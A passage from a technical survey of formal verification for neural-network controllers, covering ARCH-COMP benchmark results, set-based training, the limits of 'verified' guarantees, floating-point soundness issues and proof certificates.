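speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance,

with distances in metres. The plant is linear, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and acts once a second.

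Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes the safe set exactly. But a simpler requirement would not prevent the problem that CORA's developers report, in which the computed set "explodes over time" even though the simulated runs look stable.

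The initial set also leaves almost no margin below the speed limit. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity coordinate between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. At the nearest corner, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest initial speed is 0.396, so verification fails if the enclosure overestimates the speed there by 2%. JuliaReach did verify the controller when its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198.

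### CartPole

In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. Position and angle can each start up to 0.1 away, so the computed set of reachable states has to become 100 times narrower in both.

The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, while the cruise-control and quadrotor problems have 50 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency, since every step can add error. CROWN-Reach's results list "unknown" for "Balancing", which is probably CartPole.

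CORA succeeded after its developers reduced the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. Covering the full set would take three such boxes per dimension, or 81 in total, and about five hours at 227 seconds each. This assumes that boxes near the edge are as easy as the one in the middle, which may not be true.

### Progress since 2019

The first competition for neural-network control systems, in 2019, had three tools and five benchmarks. There were ten benchmarks by 2022, and there have been 12 since 2024. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop methods often had large over-approximation errors.

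In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported that some tools had become up to ten times faster within a year. Progress then slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results comparable to the previous year's on the same benchmarks, with small improvements in speed and one more problem verified by CORA. In 2026, the tools again solved essentially the same problems, and NNV, which had taken part in 2025, was absent.

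The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach became faster. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU controller, from 40 to 14 minutes on the less robust double pendulum, and from 16 to 7 seconds on the unicycle. It used the same number of boxes on these problems in both years, so the gain came from faster code, not from tighter sets. The developers had rewritten their Taylor-model libraries after changes to the Julia compiler slowed the old ones down, so part of the gain may be recovered speed. JuliaReach became slower on a few problems, such as the navigation controller trained on sets, where its time rose from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds.

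### The size of the initial set

JuliaReach's results for TORA show how much the initial set matters. The ReLU controller took about 450 times as long to verify as the sigmoid one, but its initial set was also larger. Each of the four state variables could start anywhere in a range 0.1 wide for the ReLU controller, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the sigmoid controller. The longer time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ReLU networks are harder to verify.

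JuliaReach divided the larger set into 240 boxes, each 0.02 to 0.033 wide in every dimension, which is about as large as the sigmoid controller's whole initial set. Each box took 0.27 seconds for 20 control steps, compared with 0.15 seconds for the sigmoid controller's 10 steps. The time per box and control step is therefore almost the same, and the number of boxes explains nearly all of the difference in total time.

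A plant with more state variables can be easier to verify if its initial set is small. The attitude-control benchmark, a rotating rigid body, has six state variables, and its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each variable starts in a range 0.01 wide, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the benchmark in three to seven seconds. The double pendulum has only four state variables, but each starts in a range 0.3 wide. CROWN-Reach needed 225 boxes to verify its less robust controller.

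### Control steps and stability

A problem's difficulty depends less on the number of control steps than on whether the computed set shrinks or grows at each step. The less robust double pendulum runs for only 20 steps and the cruise controller for 50, yet all four tools verified the cruise controller in less than four seconds.

A simplified model shows how this depends on both the stability of the loop and the size of the set. Let w be the width of the computed set. Suppose that the true system multiplies it by λ in each control step, and that the tool's approximation adds an error proportional to w², as is typical when a straight line replaces a smooth curve:

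next width = λw + cw².

With λ = 0.9 and c = 1, the true system is stable, because its reachable sets shrink by 10% per step. The computed set also shrinks if its initial width is below (1 − λ)/c = 0.1. For example, a width of 0.09 falls to 0.0891 after one step and eventually approaches zero. If the initial width is 0.11, the set grows to 0.1111 after one step and keeps growing. Its width is still below 0.24 after 20 steps but exceeds 35 after 29.

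In this model, shrinking the initial set slightly can make a failed proof succeed, and the computed set can grow without bound even though every simulated run settles down. The critical width is smaller when the loop is less stable, with λ closer to 1. If λ is above 1, the set grows from any starting width, and a proof is possible only if the time horizon ends before the set becomes too wide.

For ReLU networks, the enclosure error is proportional to w itself while a neuron is unstable, so it directly raises the growth factor until the set is small enough for the neuron to become stable.

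### One robot, two controllers

The navigation benchmark isolates the effect of the controller, which comparisons between different benchmarks cannot do because their plants and initial sets also differ. Its two controllers steer the same robot from the same initial set past the same obstacle, and both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. They differ only in training, since one learned by standard reinforcement learning and the other from whole sets of states.

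CORA verified the controller trained on sets about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the set-trained controller instead of 640, and took a sixth of the time. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller, and the same was true of NNV in 2025.

CORA's developers invented this training method and based it on zonotopes, but it also helped CROWN-Reach, which uses linear bounds and Taylor models. The training evidently made the controller's behaviour easier to verify in general, not just with CORA. However, the comparison involves only one network of each kind.

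### How set-based training works

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, first developed the method for classifiers. Ordinary training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, or target. Set-based training adds a penalty for large output sets. For each training example, it works as follows:

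1. Place a box around the input that extends a distance ε in every direction.
2. Pass the box through the network as a zonotope, as a verifier would. The result is an output zonotope with a centre c and generators G.
3. Compute the combined loss (1 − τ) · L(t, c) + (τ/ε) · size(G), where L is the ordinary loss for the target t. The size is the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs.
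4. Calculate how the loss changes with the centre and with each generator, trace these changes back through the layers, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and small output sets.

For a network with a single weight, y = wx, a box of radius ε around x gives an output zonotope with centre wx and one generator, wε, so the penalty is τ|w|. Training therefore favours a smaller weight, which makes the output less sensitive to the input. In a larger network, the penalty also includes the generators that unstable neurons add, so training reduces the enclosure's error as well as the size of the true output set.

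A loose enclosure would penalise the network for errors introduced by the method, so Koller and colleagues use a tighter enclosure than DeepZ's for tanh and sigmoid. For tanh with inputs s between −1 and 1, their enclosure is 0.76s ± 0.08, while DeepZ's is 0.42s ± 0.34.

A controller that learns by trial and error has no target output. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to an algorithm with two networks. The *actor* is the controller itself, and the *critic* learns to predict the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. The algorithm repeats these steps:

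1. Place a box around the current state and pass it through the actor. The result is a set of actions.
2. Apply the centre of this set to the simulated plant, with some random noise so that the actor tries new actions. Record the reward and the next state.
3. Train the critic on a random sample of recorded steps.
4. Adjust the actor so that the centre moves towards actions the critic rates more highly and the set of actions becomes smaller.

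In a more expensive variant, the action sets also pass through the critic, and the training penalises large sets of predicted rewards.

### What the training costs

A controller that reacts less strongly to its input may also perform worse. In Wendl and colleagues' experiments with a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the controller trained with sets only in the actor was the most robust, but it reached its goal more slowly. Such controllers can perform worse than standard ones when there is little or no measurement error, and a larger weight on the size penalty increases this loss.

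Training also takes longer. On three small control problems, using sets in the actor increased training time by 58% to 85%, and using them in both networks made training about five times as long. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using sets in the actor alone made training almost eight times as long.

In return, Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting controllers under measurement errors up to nine times larger than with the other methods. They also tested *adversarial training*, which exposes the network to individual inputs chosen to mislead it. Networks trained this way resisted the type of attack used in training, but their guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than with standard training.

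The results for image classifiers are more mixed. Koller and colleagues compared their method with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and with IBP and SABR, two methods that pass intervals through the network. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of unchanged images the network classified correctly. The second is the percentage for which a single zonotope pass proved that no small change to the image makes the network misclassify it.

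| Training method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.4 / 0 | 83.0 / 0 | 28.1 / 0 |
| IBP | 97.8 / 95.6 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 9.6 / 2.9 |
| SABR | 97.9 / 92.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 13.7 / 3.7 |
| Set-based | 98.8 / 95.9 | 63.9 / 37.8 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

Set-based training led to the most proofs only on the digits. On CIFAR-10 it classified more images correctly than the interval methods but led to slightly fewer proofs than SABR, and on TinyImageNet almost no proofs succeeded. TRADES was the most accurate on unchanged images in every case, but a single zonotope pass proved nothing about its networks. A verifier that splits neurons might prove more.

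### Do the benchmarks flatter the tools?

The developers of the competing tools also organise the competition and help choose its problems. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the choice required compromises and may favour some tools over others. Anyone can join the online forum where the problems are selected, and the code behind the results is public, but several features of the competition probably still make the tools look better than they would on a new problem.

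The 12 benchmarks have stayed the same for three years, and developers adjust their tools to them. CORA's team tuned the settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach also use different settings for different problems. The reported times do not include this tuning. An engineer with a new system would first have to find suitable settings, and might not know whether an "unknown" result is due to the settings, the tool or the controller.

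Missing results can also mislead. The developers of immrax reported a definite verdict for everything in their table, but it covers only six of the 23 problems. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues listed 15 definite verdicts for NNV and said in one sentence that the results for all other problems were unknown.

Many of the initial sets are also very small. The attitude-control proof covers a box 0.01 wide in each of six dimensions. Covering a range of 0.1 in each dimension would require a million boxes of this size, which would take CROWN-Reach 37 days at 3.2 seconds per box. Larger boxes might work, but the published result does not show how large they could be.

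The organisers kept the docking and CartPole benchmarks even though no tool has fully solved either, and they call for larger networks and more complex plants in future. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes the practical use of current tools as still limited for systems with many dimensions and long time horizons.

The competition also cannot include systems that no tool can analyse. Wendl and colleagues note that existing tools do not support the complex dynamics of the simulated robots common in reinforcement learning research. For Hopper, one of these robots, they could only test the controller with random noise and deliberate attacks, because no verification tool they knew of could compute the system's reachable sets.

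## What does a "verified" result guarantee in a safety-critical system?

A "verified" result is a proof about a mathematical model of the system. It guarantees safety in the real system only if the plant follows the model's equations, the system starts in the stated initial set and the specification captures what safety requires. The guarantee extends only to the time horizon. Most tools also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, and the tool itself has to be correct.

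### The plant and its surroundings

Three tools verified the closed-loop competition's single-pendulum controller, which acts every 0.05 seconds. The same controller fails if it reacts continuously, as immrax assumes. Control at very short intervals is almost continuous, so an engineer who installed a faster computer and shortened the sampling interval far enough could make this verified controller unsafe.

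Sasaki and colleagues report contradictory results for immrax on the attitude-control benchmark. Their table for immrax lists the benchmark as falsified, but the text beside it says that immrax verified it, as did the other three tools. The problem description may have caused the confusion, because it requires the system to avoid an unsafe set but then gives the aim as showing that this requirement does not hold.

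The pendulum model also has no friction and a gravitational acceleration of 1. The proof does not apply to a real pendulum on Earth, where the value is 9.81 metres per second squared and holding the pendulum at a given angle would take about ten times the torque.

The model also includes the behaviour of other road users and pilots. In the cruise-control problem, the leading car slows by about 2 metres per second every second. In an emergency, a car can brake about four times as hard and stop from 32 metres per second within 64 metres. The proof does not show whether the car behind would react in time to such a stop.

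A model can include a disturbance to account for modeling errors. Among the 12 benchmarks, only the unicycle's differential equations have one, an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. On its own, this error changes the speed by at most 0.001 over the ten seconds.

### What the specification leaves out

A verdict can depend heavily on exactly how the problem is specified, as the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark shows. When the pilot's aircraft initially descends at 22.5 feet per second, the tools verified the system for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but CORA and CROWN-Reach falsified it for one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

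The benchmark requires two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, but they start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally. A "verified" result therefore covers only the period up to 15 seconds before they would meet. Conversely, a violation after two seconds is not yet a near collision, which the benchmark defines as both less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. The model also assumes that the other aircraft flies level throughout.

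Even the units can change what a tool analyses. Sasaki and colleagues give the climb rates in the instructions as 1,500 or 2,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. They presumably mean feet per minute. A tool that used the printed unit would analyse a pilot who keeps accelerating because the instructed rate can never be reached.

### Beyond the time horizon

The cruise controller's proof covers five seconds. The leading car drives at 32 metres per second or more in every initial state, but by the end it has slowed to about 23. The final states therefore lie outside the initial set, so an engineer cannot simply apply the proof again to the next five seconds.

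An *invariant set*, like the region marked as safe in the open-loop competition's cersyve benchmark, solves this problem. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, use a version for sampled controllers. A set S is invariant if two conditions hold for every start in S:

- After one control period, the system is in S again.
- During the period, the system stays in the safe region.

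The system may leave S between samples, as long as it remains safe and returns to S by the next sample. By induction, a system that starts in S is then safe forever, although the tool has analysed only one period.

In the one-neuron system, let S be [−1, 1], and suppose that every state outside S is unsafe. The exact next set is [−1, 0.5], which lies inside S, and the state never leaves S on the way. The zonotope enclosure [−1, 0.75] is also enough to prove this. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1], which extends beyond S, so the proof fails.

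Finding a suitable set is the difficult part. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find invariant sets for AI-controlled systems. The verifier takes a function, a box of inputs, a candidate set for the outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

Hellwig and colleagues compute a *control envelope*, the set of all safe control inputs in each state. Any controller that stays within the envelope is safe, so nobody has to analyse the network. A simple program can check each of the network's commands and replace those outside the envelope. In one example, the method keeps a moving mass within position and speed limits despite disturbances of up to a tenth of the largest control acceleration. But both of the paper's examples have only two state variables.

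Another way to cover longer operation is to repeat the analysis while the system runs. A car could measure its state and compute the reachable set for the next five seconds. JuliaReach took about half a second to verify the cruise controller on the competition's server, so the result would still cover about 4.5 seconds, during which the car could repeat the check. The initial set must allow for all measurement error, and the car needs a fallback, such as a braking manoeuvre already proved safe, in case a check returns "unknown". Online analysis is still too slow for the quadrotor, because JuliaReach needed ten seconds to analyse five seconds of flight, even from a very small initial set.

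### Rounding errors

Computers round almost every result, so properties that hold for real numbers can fail in computer arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

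Floating-point errors can invalidate a proof about a whole network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that violate properties a complete verifier had reported as proved. It also describes networks built so that an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

The standard remedy for rounding errors is interval arithmetic with *outward rounding*. When the computer cannot store a bound exactly, it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the exact result. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the interval may not contain the result the deployed network computes.

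The order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1. Graphics processors and software libraries may add in different orders, and the order can vary between runs.

Szász and colleagues designed four networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculations. All ten verifier configurations they tested gave unsound results for at least two of them. Outward rounding is enough if the deployed network always calculates in one fixed order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, may be another solution.

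Developers could also verify the program that runs the network, instead of its mathematical description. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% and wrong ones for 3%, so this approach is not yet reliable.

Rounding error is probably manageable if nobody has designed the controller to exploit it. An engineer can bound the error and add it to the plant model as a disturbance. For example, if the one-neuron controller's output is wrong by at most 0.00001, the next set grows by 0.00001 at each end. A proof with a reasonable safety margin still holds with this added error.

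### Certificates for network verifiers

Verification tools also contain bugs. In the 2026 open-loop competition, Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including 58 for nnenum and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a numerical tolerance, so when one tool proved a property and another refuted it, both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, a counterexample can overrule another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly.

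A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. To make a "verified" result checkable too, a tool can produce a *proof certificate*, which a much simpler program checks. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for the verifier Marabou.

Take the one-neuron system and ask whether the next state n can be 0.6 or more. If y is the neuron's output, the system's equation is

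x − 0.5y − n = 0.

The certificate splits the problem into two cases:

- *Inactive:* x ≤ 0 and y = 0. The left-hand side is then at most −0.6, so it cannot be zero.
- *Active:* x − y = 0. Subtracting half of this equation from the first gives 0.5x − n = 0. Since x ≤ 1 and n ≥ 0.6, the left-hand side is at most −0.1, which is again a contradiction.

For each case, the certificate stores only the multipliers of the equations, which are 1 for the first case and 1 and −0.5 for the second. *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution, and the simplex method can produce them as it runs. The checker multiplies the equations by the stored numbers, adds them up, inserts the bounds and confirms that the splits cover all cases. It doesn't have to implement the simplex method or the rules for choosing splits.

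The checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved its mathematical core correct. The new checker is more reliable but slower.

Producing certificates also slows verification, because the verifier has to switch off some optimisations, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The certificates can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by 37% to 82% on average, but probably no method can keep them all short. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that polynomial-size proofs for every safe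 network would imply NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Checking a reachable set

Until recently, no comparable checker existed for set-based tools. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) presents the first one for Taylor models. The checker handles plants with polynomial differential equations but does not handle neural networks.

For each time step, the checker repeats the test that justifies the Taylor model's remainder. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x, it would accept a remainder of 0.03 and reject one of 0.02.

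Qian and Platzer extracted 17 certificates from three tools for problems used in past competitions. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. Eight of the nine rejected certificates failed at the first time step.

A failed test does not prove that the computed set is wrong. In the example, the true error is at most 0.019, so even a remainder of 0.02 would be correct. But the failures led Qian and Platzer to implementation problems in both tools. Because of these problems, the tools computed sets on other examples that missed some reachable states. This matters for neural controllers because CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for the plant. The tests included no neural controllers, so it is not known whether these problems affect any verdict in that competition.

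The checker is fast enough for practical use. It checked the longest certificate, which has 134,888 time steps, in 31 minutes. A second checker, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, needed almost nine minutes for the first ten of these steps, and for most other problems it could not complete one step in a reasonable time.

Hellwig and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had formally verified a zonotope tool. Their method for proving that one zonotope lies inside another uses a fast numerical program to find a matrix, which KeYmaera X then checks exactly. In their two examples, however, they checked containment only by looking at a plot.

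### Practical uses and aviation rules

Hellwig and colleagues report that researchers have used the logic behind KeYmaera X to prove safety properties in air traffic control, train control and ground robots. One of these projects built a "safety net" for robots that drive from waypoint to waypoint. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to analyse a learned component from aviation, the ACAS Xu prototype.

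The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for such components. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 that would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA bases this work on its existing guidance on machine learning, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

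That guidance includes *learning assurance*, the steps by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The guidance sets objectives but leaves the choice of tools largely open, so a developer could submit a reachability proof as evidence but is not required to. EASA also examined formal methods in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*.

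In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to a system's effect on safety, including evidence on training data, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring in operation. A reachability proof mainly concerns the system's expected performance, so it could form only one part of an application for approval.

### Is the proof worth its cost?

The main argument for a proof is that even millions of simulations can miss a rare violation. The computation takes seconds for a small plant, and took less than an hour even for the quadrotor. That is little effort compared with the damage an accident could cause, although choosing the tool's settings and modelling the plant may take much longer.

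The main argument against checking certificates with exact arithmetic is that the model may contain larger errors than the proof can tolerate. Rounding typically changes a 32-bit floating-point number in about the seventh digit, while gravity in the pendulum benchmark differs from Earth's by a factor of ten. Exact arithmetic does not correct errors in the model.

Engineers can test how much model error a proof tolerates by adding a disturbance to the plant's equations and increasing it until verification fails. The cruise controller probably tolerates a fair amount, because a car that held its speed would still have about 15 metres to spare. The spacecraft-docking problem starts with almost no margin below the speed limit, so even a tiny measurement error could matter. If the real system deviates from the model by more than the proof allows, the engineer needs a better model or a more robust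 controller, rather than a more precise verification tool.
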